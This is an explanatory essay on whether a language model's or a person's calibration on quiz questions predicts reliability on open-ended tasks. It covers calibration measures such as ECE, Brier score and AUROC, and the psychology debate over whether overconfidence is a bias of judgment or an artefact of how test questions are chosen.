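# Does a language model's calibration on quiz questions carry over to consequential open-ended tasks?

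## What calibration means and what it would take for a quiz result to carry over

Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often that judge is right. The judge may be a person, a weather service or a computer program. Confidence here means the probability the judge gives that its answer is right or that its attempt will succeed. A judge is calibrated if 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The idea predates the term. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, recounts that the government astronomer of Western Australia proposed in 1906 that every weather prediction carry a number for the forecaster's confidence.

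Psychologists have mostly studied calibration with general-knowledge quizzes, and AI researchers now do much the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Quizzes are easy to run and mark. But people usually want to rely on a model's confidence in other kinds of work, such as a diagnosis, a forecast, or a software project that takes the model hours. People disagree about whether a good quiz result is evidence about that kind of work, partly because they use "carries over" to mean different things.

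### A calibration test from start to finish

In a typical question from *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989), the subject picks which city is farther north, London or New York, and then circles a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the pick is correct. The scale starts at 50% because anyone less sure than that should have picked the other city.

A single answer is almost no evidence about calibration, because even a well-calibrated person is wrong on 30% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. The tester therefore needs many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe grouping the answers by stated confidence, working out the proportion correct in each group, and plotting that proportion against the stated confidence. The points fall on the diagonal if the person is calibrated and below it if the person is overconfident.

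Here is an invented judge who has answered 20 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Proportion correct | Confidence minus proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | +0.10 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +0.10 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | −0.10 |
| All (mean 75%) | 20 | 14 | 70% | +0.05 |

The simplest summary is the overconfidence score:

overconfidence score = mean confidence − proportion correct

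For this judge the score is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, a slight overconfidence. A negative score would mean underconfidence. The score can understate miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Here the underconfidence at 50% offsets part of the overconfidence at higher confidence levels.

Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling by ignoring the sign of each gap. The tester divides the answers into confidence bins and computes:

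ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |proportion correct − mean confidence|

That gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.10, twice the overconfidence score. ECE is the usual measure in machine learning, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses it as the main measure. Psychologists had a formula of the same form by 1961, called "mean absolute discrepancy".

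ECE needs a lot of data. With five answers in the 70% bin, the nearest possible results are 60% and 80% correct, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would show a gap of at least 0.10 there. ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. These choices can change which method scores best, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026).

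The Brier score does without bins. It scores every answer separately, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The invented judge's 20 answers add up to 4.20, which averages to a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who guesses at random and always says 50% would score 0.25.

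The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), assesses discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented judge has 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which makes 84 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 38 pairs, and 28 pairs are ties, so AUROC is (38 + 14) / 84, or about 0.62.

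### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Now suppose a second judge gets the same 14 answers right and says "70%" every time. The overconfidence score and the ECE are both zero, so this judge is perfectly calibrated. But the AUROC is 0.5, and the judge's confidence is useless to anyone who wants to know which answers to check. To get this result, a judge only needs to know the base rate, the overall share of answers that turn out right.

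The second judge's Brier score is 0.21, exactly the same as the first judge's. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 why this can happen, by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on the base rate, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both judges. Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distances between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when a judge sorts the answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The first judge's resolution of 0.01 offsets a miscalibration of 0.01. The second judge has zero for both.

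Real people show the same trade-off. Yates and colleagues gave the same 29 questions to 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan. The groups had nearly identical overall Brier scores, 0.226 in Beijing and 0.220 in Michigan. The Beijing group was much more overconfident, with a median overconfidence score of 0.134 against 0.072, but it was also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

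Someone can discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a subject who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, and who is right 60% of the time. Her AUROC is a perfect 1. But her mean confidence is 86%, so her overconfidence score is 0.26, and her Brier score of about 0.26 is worse than the random guesser's. Anyone who learned her habit could still tell from her confidence exactly which answers were wrong.

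### Reading a language model's confidence

With a person, the tester asks for a number. With a language model there are several places to look.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. It is harder to measure confidence this way for free answers because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the probability is split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

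The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a mixed method in which the model gives its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Each digit stands for the middle of a ten-point range, so 9 means 0.95, and the method averages these values across all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model puts 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on the digit 5, its confidence is 0.79, whereas the written digit 9 alone would give 0.95.

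A researcher can also ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, the confidence in that answer is 70%. Another method is to train a separate predictor on a record of the model's past successes and failures. This is often a "linear probe", a simple formula that takes the model's internal activations and outputs a probability of being right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) lists one more family of methods, self-evaluation, in which the model grades its own answer.

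Different readings of a model's confidence can disagree badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their stated numbers distinguish right answers from wrong ones at close to chance, while linear probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which reading of its confidence is used.

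It also matters whether the confidence is about an answer or piece of work that already exists (after-the-fact confidence) or an attempt still to come (in-advance confidence). *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws a closely related distinction between the chance that one particular answer is correct and the chance that the model gets the question right on a fresh attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. The ideal confidence before it starts is 60%, but once it has produced an answer, that answer is either right or wrong.

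The gap between the two matters in practice. Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would solve each of a set of math problems at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. A probe trained to estimate the model's success rate on each problem had an error of 0.013. Someone deciding whether to give a model a day's work needs an estimate beforehand, but most quiz results are about answers already given.

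### Four things "carrying over" could mean

A claim that quiz calibration carries over to other tasks could be any of these:

1. Average overconfidence: the judge's overconfidence score is about the same on the new tasks as on the quiz.
2. Discrimination: the judge still gives higher confidence to successes than to failures, about as reliably as before.
3. Ranking of judges: the people or models that did best on the quiz also do best on the new tasks, even if all of them do worse.
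4. Trained skill: practice that improves calibration on the quiz also improves it on tasks that were not in the practice.

Requiring average overconfidence to stay the same across tasks is a strict test. If the invented judge moves to tasks with a 40% success rate and keeps a mean confidence of 75%, the overconfidence score rises from 0.05 to 0.35. To keep the score at 0.05, the judge's mean confidence would have to fall by 30 points, to 45%. People's confidence seldom moves that far, and overconfidence tends to be larger on harder sets of questions, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. The same judge will therefore often get different scores on two sets that differ in difficulty.

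A judge who discriminates well but is poorly calibrated can be corrected by relabelling their confidence levels. Guo and colleagues did this for neural networks that classify images and documents, using "temperature scaling", which adjusts a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out examples. It repaired most of the miscalibration on most of their datasets, but they assumed that the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution. On a new kind of task, the old correction may be wrong even if the judge still discriminates well, and then somebody has to collect outcomes on the new tasks and fit it again. AUROC is also imperfect evidence about the judge because, as Fleming and Lau explain, it shifts with performance. A person who is purely guessing cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, however good their self-knowledge is elsewhere.

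Someone choosing between two models needs to know how they rank, and a ranking can carry over even when the averages do not. But the ranking can depend on the measure. The Beijing and Michigan students would swap places if they were ranked by discrimination instead of calibration.

A single set of scores cannot show whether calibration is a trained skill, because that depends on the effect of practice. The evidence so far is mixed for both people and language models. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in calibration and found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on one confidence task does not reliably help with others, and that training on several kinds at once works better.

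### How a quiz differs from an open-ended task

Psychologists often discuss this problem as one of ecological validity, which today usually means whether a test result holds in the setting it is supposed to describe. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, meant something narrower: how well a cue, such as wrinkles, predicts what it is a cue for, such as age. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) trace how later writers confused this with Brunswik's separate proposals about experimental design, and complain that researchers now use the term to dismiss experiments without saying which setting the results were supposed to fit. The modern meaning is the relevant one for quizzes and AI models, and the complaint is fair, so it helps to specify how quizzes differ from the tasks their results are supposed to describe.

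One difference is that a test-maker writes or selects quiz questions, often because they are hard or surprising, whereas real tasks come up because somebody needs them done. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong with some confidence. A result from a selected sample may not hold for the reference class, the full set of cases to which people want to apply it. The obvious remedy is to draw a representative sample from that class.

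Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. A quiz has an answer key, but a market analysis or a research plan can be partly right, or right in one of many acceptable ways, so someone has to decide what counts as a success. If a grader raises the pass mark and the success rate falls from 70% to 50%, a model that reports 70% confidence goes from calibrated to overconfident without having changed. Agreement among samples can also be a misleading measure of confidence, because a model that gives five different good answers to the same request will look unsure. Even for quiz questions, Lichtenstein and colleagues knew of only one researcher in 1976 who had studied calibration without answer choices.

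Long tasks also have many steps, and calibration on the steps does not guarantee calibration on the whole. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which one coin flip decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, and the model correctly says "50%" for each. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of finishing the task. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails. The step confidences are perfectly calibrated in both cases, but they contain no information about how the failures are linked. In an agentic task, one that a model carries out through many actions such as running code or searching the web, the model may also notice a failed step and try again, so a failed step does not always mean a failed task.

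Finally, a quiz counts all mistakes equally, and so does ECE. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 decisions are routine and perfectly calibrated, while the other five are irreversible, and the model gives those 90% confidence with a true success rate of 40%. The ECE is 0.025, which looks excellent. Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin when the stakes are high, which would be 0.50 here if the five irreversible decisions had their own bin. The stakes also determine which confidence levels matter most. If a failed action does nine times as much harm as a successful one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%, so calibration around 90% matters far more than calibration at 60%.

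## The view that quizzes reveal a bias in human judgment

Many of the psychologists who first measured overconfidence concluded that it comes from people's judgment rather than from the quiz. In their view, people misuse evidence when they judge how much they know. A quiz makes this error easy to measure, but they expected the same person to make it when choosing a treatment or backing a business.

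### The size of the gap, and where it reverses

According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1977 that people were right on only 70% to 85% of the answers they gave with 100% confidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) point out in *Reasons for Confidence* that people were also confident enough in these answers to risk money on them.

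Also in 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked whether people who know more are also better judges of how much they know. In one task, people guessed whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their mean confidence was 68%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found the hard–easy effect on general-knowledge questions. People were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

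The reversal rules out the simplest version of the view, that people just think too highly of themselves, because such people would be overconfident on easy questions too. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) describes the fault as insensitivity, meaning that people's confidence does not vary enough with how much they know. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that even experts in probability took too little account of how hard the questions were.

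### Warnings, pay and clearer instructions

In 1982, Fischhoff reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and concluded that warnings, rewards and clearer instructions had failed to remove it. This suggests that overconfidence doesn't come only from carelessness or from misunderstanding the scale. Fischhoff and Slovic, in *A Little Learning*, even told people that one of their tasks was virtually impossible, but this reduced their overconfidence only modestly.

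*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes a manuscript by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky on an experiment that combined several of these remedies. They explained calibration to 55 students, told them that their confidence ratings would set the terms of a betting game, and warned them that both overconfidence and underconfidence would count against them. The 26 students who played for cash got 47% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 60%. The 29 who took part for course credit got 43% right with a mean confidence of 53%. The two groups came from different courses and everyone received the instructions, so the experiment cannot show how much each remedy helped. With the remedies combined, mean confidence still exceeded accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points.

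Some procedures do reduce overconfidence, but Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected that these mostly hinted to people how to change their responses. Someone can improve an overconfidence score by taking ten points off every stated probability, without knowing any better which answers are wrong. Training may work like this too. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training study, people got feedback after each of 11 sessions, but almost all the improvement came after the first. They also reported that about a third of their subjects already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks, so not everyone needed training.

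### Looking for reasons on one side

A stronger case for a bias in human judgment requires an explanation of how the bias arises. Koriat and colleagues proposed that people settle on an answer and then think mainly of reasons that support it. *Known Unknowns* (2015) applies this idea beyond quizzes, suggesting that the same tendency contributed to overconfidence that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction.

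To test the idea, Koriat and colleagues had people answer ten quiz questions in the usual way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each option. The overconfidence score fell from 0.091 to 0.028. Only about a third of the improvement came from lower confidence, and the rest from more right answers. Confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer, but had zero correlation with the strength of the reasons against it.

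In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, as one would expect if people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, although the fall in the overconfidence score, from 0.074 to 0.052, was not significant by itself. Writing one reason of each kind had no significant effect. Koriat and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that people who had just defended their answer tended only to qualify that defence when they had to contradict it.

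*Option Fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later researchers had trouble replicating the benefit of listing reasons. It proposes a different kind of one-sidedness, in which people build an explanation for the more familiar option and hardly think about the other. In the paper's first experiment, 184 students took a two-option quiz on personal finance. Some rated their confidence in the usual way, while others saw each option by itself and gave the probability that it was true. The researchers then rescaled each pair of ratings to add up to 100%, so 80% and 40% became 67% and 33%.

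Rating the options separately reduced overconfidence by lowering confidence, with no significant difference in accuracy. When students gave their preferred option more than 75%, they gave the other one more than 25% in 23% to 43% of cases, depending on whether they had to choose an answer first. In a second experiment, students also had to explain why each option might be true. Their overconfidence fell further, and on some questions they were underconfident.

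This method, too, may just lead people to give lower numbers. But Sieck and colleagues also varied how tempting the wrong option was. With the usual method, a more tempting wrong option reduced accuracy a good deal (an effect size of 0.68) and confidence very little (0.15). When students chose an answer and then rated each option separately, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.66 and 0.67. Separate ratings therefore seem to have made students notice difficulty they would otherwise have missed. The difference was weaker in the second experiment and not statistically significant.

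It is less clear when the one-sided search happens. If people start defending an answer once they have committed to it, choosing first should raise their confidence. But Sandy Campbell's doctoral dissertation reports seven studies in which people who chose first were less confident in their top answer than people who rated all the answers at once, especially on difficult questions. This fits better with Sieck and colleagues' account, in which being asked a second time leads people to search their memory again, and they may then think of the neglected option.

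### Strong evidence and reliable evidence

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, offered a broader account that also explains underconfidence. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate is strong evidence with little weight. They argued that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight.

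A coin makes the difference exact. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, but nobody knows which side, and both are equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5:

odds of a heads bias = 1.5^(heads − tails)

The odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins both give a surplus of three, so both give odds of about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. The surplus equals the number of spins (weight) multiplied by the difference between the proportions of heads and tails (strength), and a correct judge would fully account for both.

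An earlier version of the paper, included in Tversky's 1990 report, gives the median answers of students who judged such samples, with a $20 prize for the most accurate.

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability of a heads bias | Students' median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 93% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were somewhat overconfident about small, lopsided samples and very underconfident about large, nearly even ones. They were almost sure after five straight heads, but not far from 50% confident after 19 heads in 33 spins, which is equally good evidence.

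Quiz questions seldom come with a sample size, but the same error could arise. Someone asked whether London or New York is farther north may think of New York's snowy winters. This impression is strong, but winter cold is an unreliable guide to latitude, and London is farther north. People often have only impressions like this on hard questions, so they are overconfident, while on easy ones they have plenty of reliable knowledge and give it too little credit. In his 1992 report on the same project, Tversky says the account can explain the effect of difficulty in this way.

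The account can also be tested outside the quiz, since people have extensive evidence about their own tastes and much less about future events. In the 1990 manuscript, 60 students predicted how they would answer an opinion poll months later. Their mean confidence was 81%, and 87% of their predictions were right. Another 111 students gave probabilities for twelve events in the coming two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would avoid losing their next two games. Their mean confidence was 77%, and they were right 62% of the time. This 15-point gap is a rough figure because there were only twelve events, and one upset would have counted against a large share of the students at once.

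If Griffin and Tversky are right, a person's way of weighing evidence carries over from a quiz to other tasks, but their degree of overconfidence may not. The same person could be overconfident about a stranger and underconfident about their own plans.

### Overconfidence on randomly drawn questions

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed the main rival view, that overconfidence comes from test-makers choosing misleading questions. To avoid such selection, Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state had the larger population, the higher voter turnout and the higher high-school graduation rate. People got 68% right on population, 51% on voting and just under 50% on graduation, and they were overconfident on all three.

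The comparison between voting and graduation is the most informative. People were more overconfident about graduation even though the two topics were about equally hard, so difficulty alone cannot account for the difference. Griffin and Tversky's explanation was that people have vivid impressions of how educated a state is, perhaps from its famous universities, but these impressions are a poor guide to its graduation rate.

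In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) used such results to reply to Gigerenzer. They accepted that deliberately choosing surprising questions can create spurious overconfidence. But they argued that random selection had removed overconfidence only in studies with fairly easy questions, and that overconfidence had persisted in studies with slightly harder ones. They also doubted that anyone could define a random sample of questions about politics or baseball. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1996) also concluded that random selection does not eliminate overconfidence.

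Predictions of real events avoid the problem of trick questions. Heath and Tversky recruited people who considered themselves experts on football but not politics, or the reverse, and had them predict football games and the state results of the 1988 presidential election. They then offered each person a choice between betting on a prediction and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning matched the person's stated confidence in that prediction. People preferred to bet on their own field, where they were right about 60% of the time, even though the matching lotteries would have won about 70% of the time. In the other field, they were right about 65% of the time. People were therefore more overconfident where they felt competent, and they were willing to bet on those predictions.

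### One answer or the whole quiz

Gigerenzer also argued that overconfidence disappears when people estimate how many questions they got right. Kahneman and Tversky cite a study by the psychologist R. S. May in which students answered questions about psychology and got 72% right. Their mean confidence in individual answers was 81%, nine points too high, but their mean estimate of their overall percentage correct was 63%, nine points too low.

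Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had expected such a discrepancy. In their account, people judge a single answer from the "inside view", by thinking about the arguments for and against it, but estimate how many answers they got right from the "outside view", by thinking about how hard the test was and how they usually do. Students and professors regularly underestimate how long a project will take even though they know that their past projects ran late. In the same way, people can be confident in each of their answers while knowing that many are wrong.

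May's students were no more accurate when estimating how many answers they had got right than when judging single answers, so asking for frequencies changed the direction of the error without removing it. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that judgments about single cases matter more, because people act on them. They give the example of a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident he will recover completely, but who is right only 75% of the time when she says this. The patient is deciding about one operation, and an accurate estimate of the surgeon's overall success rate helps him only if someone tells him what it is.

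## The view that overconfidence comes from how quiz questions are chosen

The rival view grew out of an older complaint about psychological experiments. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity", argued in the 1940s that psychologists had a double standard about sampling. They chose their test subjects carefully so that their results would hold for people in general, but gave little thought to how they chose the situations they tested, even though they expected their results to hold for situations in general too.

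Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was to sample test items as carefully as test subjects. Ideally, a researcher defines a reference class of situations and draws from it at random. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, by Hoffrage and Hertwig, describes how Brunswik approximated this in a study of how people perceive size. He interrupted a student at intervals during her daily life and had her estimate the size of whatever she noticed most. In a more typical laboratory study from the 1980s, the subject put his chin on a rest and compared white squares inside a dark box. The laboratory gives the experimenter more control, but Brunswik thought it destroyed the natural relationships between cues and what they indicate, which people rely on when they judge.

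Few psychologists took up the idea, but Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) applied it to quizzes in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. They reported that apparently no study of confidence in knowledge had drawn its questions at random from a defined reference class. They argued that people judge the reliability of their knowledge well but look overconfident because test-makers pick misleading questions.

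### How a cue becomes a confidence level

The theory covers immediate confidence, not confidence reached after long reflection. Suppose someone is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants.

People first try to recall the answer or deduce it by elimination. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can say with 100% confidence that Bonn is larger. Someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can conclude that a car marked P comes from Portugal. But recall and elimination settle only about 19% of quiz questions, by one estimate that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite. Because memory is sometimes wrong, the theory allows for some overconfidence among answers given with 100% confidence.

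When people can't recall which of the two cities is larger, they look for a cue. They treat the cities as members of a reference class, such as all cities in Germany, and search for a fact that tends to go with size in that class. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. In the 1988/89 season, this cue had a validity of 91%, meaning that when only one of two large West German cities had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time.

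A cue helps only if the person knows that it applies to one city and not the other. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so the person tries other cues, roughly in order of validity. They might consider whether each city is a state capital, whether it lies in the industrial Ruhr region, or how short its licence plate code is, since big cities tend to have short codes. None of these separates the two cities. Eventually the person may remember that Bonn was West Germany's capital. This cue is weaker, because Bonn was small for a capital, but it can decide the question.

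The person stops at the first usable cue and picks the city it favours. The person's confidence is the validity they have learned for that cue:

confidence = probability that the chosen city is larger, given that the cue favours it, within the reference class

If no cue is usable, the person guesses and says 50%.

Someone can therefore be calibrated while knowing very little. A person who uses only the football cue, and has learned that it is right 91% of the time, will give those answers with 91% confidence and get 91% of them right. This works only if the cue is right as often in the quiz as in the reference class.

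### Why misleading questions leave confidence unchanged

Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, give an example in which someone has to pick the larger of two cities from Australia's 20 largest, knowing only that Canberra is the capital. Five of the other cities are larger than Canberra and 14 are smaller, so choosing the capital is right in 14 of the 19 pairs that include it, or 74%. Someone who has learned this rate will choose Canberra every time, with 74% confidence, and their score will depend on which of those pairs the quiz contains.

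| Cities paired with Canberra | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 others | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| The five larger ones and five smaller ones | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
| Only the five larger ones | 74% | 0% | 74 points |

The person reasons the same way in every row. Nothing in the question "Canberra or Sydney?" shows that it is one of the exceptions, so confidence stays the same while accuracy falls.

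Quiz-makers can include too many misleading questions without meaning to trick anyone. A question about whether New York or Rome is farther north is likely to appear in a quiz because almost everybody gets it wrong, while nobody would bother to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, add that surprising facts are the ones that come to a test-maker's mind.

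### The two experiments with German cities

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues chose a reference class their subjects knew well, the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They drew 25 of these at random and asked about all 300 possible pairs. For comparison, they used 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

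In Experiment 1, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions they also estimated how many of the 50 they had got right. Experiment 2 repeated the comparison with 97 new students and a fresh random sample of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

| Experiment and questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | Estimated minus actual percentage correct |
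|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, selected general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points | about −2 points |
| 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points | about −18 points |
| 2, selected general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points | about −4 points |
| 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points | about −12 points |

In Experiment 1, students were 19 points more accurate on the city questions than on the general-knowledge questions, but only 4 points more confident. The theory predicts this pattern if the general-knowledge set contained too many questions on which good cues give the wrong answer.

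The score on the city questions is near zero partly because students were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, and these errors cancelled out. Of the answers they gave with 100% confidence, 90.8% were right, which is still much better than the 72.4% on the general-knowledge questions.

The two sets also differed in topic, and people might be better calibrated about cities. To check this, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city questions to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. People were again overconfident, with much the same calibration curve as on the general-knowledge set, so the topic was not the cause. But picking harder questions changes both how misleading and how hard a set is, so the check cannot rule out the objection that random sampling removes overconfidence only when the questions are easy. Juslin and colleagues later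 tested that objection by reviewing 130 data sets.

Experiment 1 also tested two of the standard remedies for overconfidence. Half the students got a warning, which made no detectable difference to their confidence. Half could win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group. The prize slightly raised confidence without raising accuracy, mostly among students who had not been warned. The researchers admitted that their theory could not explain this increase, but the increase was small compared with the effect of changing the questions.

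### Judging one answer and judging fifty

The theory also predicts that people will judge a whole quiz differently from a single answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues illustrate this with two wine-tasting friends. One pours a wine and the other guesses where the grapes grew. The guesser can be quite confident about each wine, because a wine's flavour usually indicates its region. But he knows that his friend likes to pick atypical bottles, so he expects to get fewer right over the evening than his confidence in each guess would suggest.

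If the friend secretly starts choosing bottles at random, the guesser's confidence in each wine will be about right, but he will underestimate how many he guessed correctly. Similarly, a person taking a quiz thinks about cities when comparing two cities, but thinks about how they usually do on quizzes when estimating their score. On a typical quiz, they should be overconfident about single answers and accurate about their score. If the questions are a random sample, their confidence in single answers should be calibrated, but they should underestimate their score.

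The results fit this pattern, which the researchers called the confidence–frequency effect. In Experiment 1, students' estimates of their scores on the general-knowledge questions were off by an average of about one question in 50. On the city questions, their estimates were about nine questions too low, and 71 of the 80 students underestimated their scores.

The accurate estimates may not show insight into how hard the questions were. In Experiment 1, the students estimated on average that they got about 51% of the general-knowledge questions right, and they actually got 53%. For the city questions, they estimated about 53% but got 72%. They seem to have assumed that they get about half of any quiz right, which happened to be true of the general-knowledge set. This fits the idea that people fall back on their usual quiz results, but it weakens the researchers' further claim that the estimates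 show people are aware of how hard the questions are. Experiment 2 supports that claim better, since the students' estimates rose from 52% on the general-knowledge questions to 63.5% on the city questions.

At the end of each experiment, students also estimated what percentage of their answers at each confidence level was right. In Experiment 1, they thought that about 73% of the answers they had given with 81% to 90% confidence were right, and about 75% actually were. So they did not take "85% confident" to mean that they would be right 85% of the time.

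In Experiment 2, the researchers told students, orally and in writing, that 100% should mean exactly that. Even so, 67 of the 97 students estimated that some of their 100% answers were wrong. When interviewed, most explained that they had been completely sure of each answer, but knew that some would turn out to be wrong and could not tell which.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also questioned whether overconfidence is an error. On the frequentist interpretation, probability applies only to long series of events, so confidence in one answer cannot violate the laws of probability. This argument is mainly about the word "bias", and it does not help the surgeon's patient in Kahneman and Tversky's example.

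### Testing whether the rating scale explains the results

Experiment 2 also tested two other explanations. One was that the rating scale had inflated students' confidence in single answers. The scale started at 50%, so students couldn't give a lower rating even if they wanted to, but they could estimate their total as anything from 0 to 50 out of 50. The researchers therefore let about half the students use a scale from 0% to 100%.

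These students gave less than 50% on only about 1% of their answers. Their overconfidence score was 14.4 points on the general-knowledge questions and 3.7 on the city questions, compared with 16.4 and 1.8 for students on the shorter scale. The scale therefore does not explain the effect. Random sampling greatly reduced overconfidence in these students but did not eliminate it, since 3.7 points is about three standard errors above zero.

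The other explanation was that people have a single feeling of confidence and turn it into a number differently when they estimate a total. If so, the number of questions the total covers shouldn't matter. The researchers had students estimate their score after every 50, 10, 5 or 2 questions. The gap between mean confidence and estimated score shrank from 18.9 points with 50 questions to 6.9 with two on the general-knowledge set, and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the city set. After two questions, students can still remember how confident they were in each answer and use that to estimate their score, but after 50 they have to rely on something else.

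### Older findings that fit, and some that do not

If selection causes overconfidence, people should be less overconfident on a hard set of questions that nobody selected than on an easier set of misleading ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this reversal of the hard–easy effect in a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, whose subjects answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of basketball games. The subjects got fewer of the games right but were less overconfident about them. The games had not yet been played, so they could not have been selected for their surprising results.

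The theory also predicts that two sets sampled in the same way should show no hard–easy effect. In a 1988 experiment by Gideon Keren, people identified letters that appeared for a short or a longer time. They got 63.5% right with the short exposure and 77.2% with the longer one, and their overconfidence score did not differ significantly from zero in either case. But people were considerably underconfident on another of Keren's visual tasks, and the theory's proponents acknowledged that it could not explain this.

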